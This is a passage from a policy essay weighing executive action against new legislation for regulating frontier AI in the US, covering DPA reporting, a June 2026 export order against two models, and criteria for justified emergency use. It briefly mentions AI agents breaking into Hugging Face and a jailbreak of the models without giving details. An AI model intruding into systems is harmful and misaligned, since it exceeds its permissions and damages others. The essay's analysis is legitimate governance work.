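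The statute's 40% chance is the hardest number to defend. Wiblin gives Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the new Congress, so they would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. He thinks some popular measures could get 70 or more Senate votes, and that Congress could attach others to bills that are hard to veto. But he does not think a supermajority yet exists for rules strong enough to slow the AI race. So 40% seems reasonable for a modest statute but too high for one that could stop a model. If the chance is below about 18%, the rule gives more expected months than the statute, even over ten years.

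Suppose a reader is unsure whether the danger will arrive at one random moment within the next 24 months or within the next 120. The rule covers 69% of the short window and 14% of the long one, while the statute covers none of the short window and 32% of the long one. A reader who had to choose between them should prefer the rule if they give the short window more than about a 20% chance. They can therefore doubt the AI Futures Project's forecast and still favor the rule.

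### What if the rule makes a statute less likely?

A president can issue a rule while Congress works on a bill, so the rule has a downside only if it makes the bill less likely to pass. Over 120 months, each percentage point drop in the bill's chances removes 0.96 months of expected protection. A drop of about 18 points, from 40% to 22%, would cancel out the 17.2 months gained from the rule.

Over 60 months, the statute provides only 14.4 expected months of protection, so the rule provides more even if it prevents the bill from passing. But this assumes that every month is equally protective. If a month under the rule protects half as much as a month under the statute, perhaps because officials can only ask questions, a fall of nine percentage points in the bill's chance of passing would cancel the rule's gain over ten years.

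Nobody has measured how using existing powers affects the chance of new legislation, and the effect could plausibly go either way. Legislators may decide that officials have dealt with the problem, and a rule that works may prevent the kind of incident that would persuade them to act. Wiblin thinks the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation did more than anything else to build support for action. On the other hand, Trump's failed orders against TikTok in 2020 did not stop Congress from passing its own law in 2024.

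Some officials want to use existing powers instead of a new statute. Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) reports that Michael considers existing law more than sufficient for AI developers and presented his promised list of applicable laws as an alternative to new legislation. He based this on his own reading and on what Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson had told him. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that Trump claimed in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

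Their worry about bad legislation is reasonable, because a bad statute is as hard to undo as a good one. But the argument from short timelines treats existing powers as a stopgap until Congress legislates, and these officials want to avoid legislation. Trump also can't easily argue from urgency, since he calls the danger a hoax. The legislation may also be less harmful than Michael fears. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, a Cato Institute article, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards a lighter law.

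### If the forecasts are wrong

Acting on a mistaken forecast could leave powers in place long after the reason for them has gone. A particular rule can expire on a set date, but officials will remember that a letter was enough to take a model off the market.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, suggest a way to act without betting on a date. They make four assumptions:

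- There is a real possibility within ten years of AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- A technology with such importance for national security will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity to provide that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

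They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparing, by collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, hiring experts and securing model weights. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money for a 5% chance of helping, because the stakes are so large and the burden on companies so small. They describe Biden's reporting rule as requiring about five companies to send an email every few months. That description omits the written answers that BIS wanted, but the burden would still have been tiny.

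Preparation is a good answer to the worry about wrong forecasts, because the country loses little if progress stalls. It helps less if the shortest forecasts are right. If capacity takes years to build, most of it won't be ready in 2027. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough, and officials would then have to use whatever powers they had.

### Punishment, defeat and silence

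The Cato Institute's fear of political punishment rests on a wider complaint that the executive can restrict an AI company without a set threshold, published reasons or a real appeal. This is slightly overstated, since Commerce cited statutes in its June letter to Anthropic and a customer sued. But Congress has limited court review of export decisions, and Commerce has never published the standard it applied. The complaint also extends beyond libertarians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in July that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*.

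Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of abuse. They think the government appears to have abused its powers in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but they also point out that in a real emergency one might want officials to do the same things, such as cutting off a supplier or forcing a change to a model. Their general safeguard against overzealous regulators is oversight by elected branches, including the White House, but that oversight is weak when the president abuses the power.

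A measure with a weak legal basis may not last. In the model, this is a modest problem over a short period, but the model omits the effect of a court ruling on later cases. If a judge had held in June that answering a foreigner's prompt is not an export, Commerce could not have used the same power against a far more dangerous AI model in 2027. An official who believes in short timelines should be especially reluctant to risk losing a strong power in a doubtful case.

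Threats could also make companies disclose less. Much of the evidence for short timelines comes from companies that chose to share it. Anthropic gave METR access, and OpenAI published its own figures on research tasks. A company that expects a finding of danger to lead to a shutdown letter has a reason not to invite outside scrutiny. So far there is no clear sign of this, since both disclosures came after the June order and after Michael's threat to use export controls again. OpenAI even wants the law to require AI developers to report how much AI is speeding up their research.

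A legal duty to report would make it harder for companies to stay silent about incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said in August that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient", according to the Institute's news page (LawAI, 2026). She called for mandatory incident reporting and clear response powers before the next major incident.

### Conditions for a justified use

The objections suggest what officials should have to show before they rely on an existing power because time is short:

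- The evidence matches the burden. A forecast can justify asking questions, but a shutdown needs evidence about a particular model.
- The ordinary meaning of the statute covers the measure.
- Officials publish their reasons and the threshold they applied, and apply it to every developer.
- The measure restricts no more than the danger requires, and the company gets a prompt hearing. Londono wants a statute that sets a clear threshold for catastrophic risk and makes the government argue for a shutdown before a judge.
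- It has an end date. A few weeks may be enough for a shutdown, while a reporting duty could reasonably last two years.
- The president supports a bill to replace it.
- A company that reports a problem honestly does better than one that hides it.

Officials could draw on existing legislative text to draft the bill. The FRONTIER Act contains a power to suspend development, and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to shut those systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

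### Two past uses

| Condition | DPA reporting, 2023–2025 | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence matches burden | Yes: a forecast, for a duty to answer questions | Disputed: a real jailbreak, but the two sides disagree about how serious it was |
| Clear statutory basis | Good for one survey, less certain for permanent reports | Weak |
| Published reasons and threshold | Yes, in the executive order and the draft rule | No |
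| Narrow scope | Yes: BIS expected no more than 15 companies | No: it covered every foreign national |
| End date | None | None announced; Commerce lifted it after 18 days |
| Bill to replace it | No statute took over | A House bill was pending, but it would mainly have widened Commerce's power |
| Honest reporting protected | Mostly: the DPA limits disclosure of confidential answers | Doubtful: the order followed a security report from one of Anthropic's investors |

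The reporting duty meets most of the conditions, while the export order meets almost none. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman calls the export order a de facto ban, which is fair, since even Americans lost access. But the order took two models off the market the same evening, which the reporting duty could not have done. If officials were right that the jailbreak could have helped someone get a cyber weapon working, a flawed order might have been justified for a weekend. Keeping it in place for 18 days is much harder to defend, because officials could have written a better one in that time.

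Most of the conditions take very little time to meet. Officials can add an end date in one sentence and publish their reasons within days, and a bill can follow the order. A clear statutory basis is different, because officials could not have turned a law about exports into a law about unsafe models, however careful they were in June. In that case, the honest course would have been to issue the narrowest defensible order and ask Congress for the missing power the same week.

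The reporting duty met neither of the two conditions that concern time, because it had no end date and no statute to succeed it. It therefore lasted only until Trump revoked it. If Congress had written the duty into law, officials could now demand the Anthropic figures that forecasters have to take on trust.
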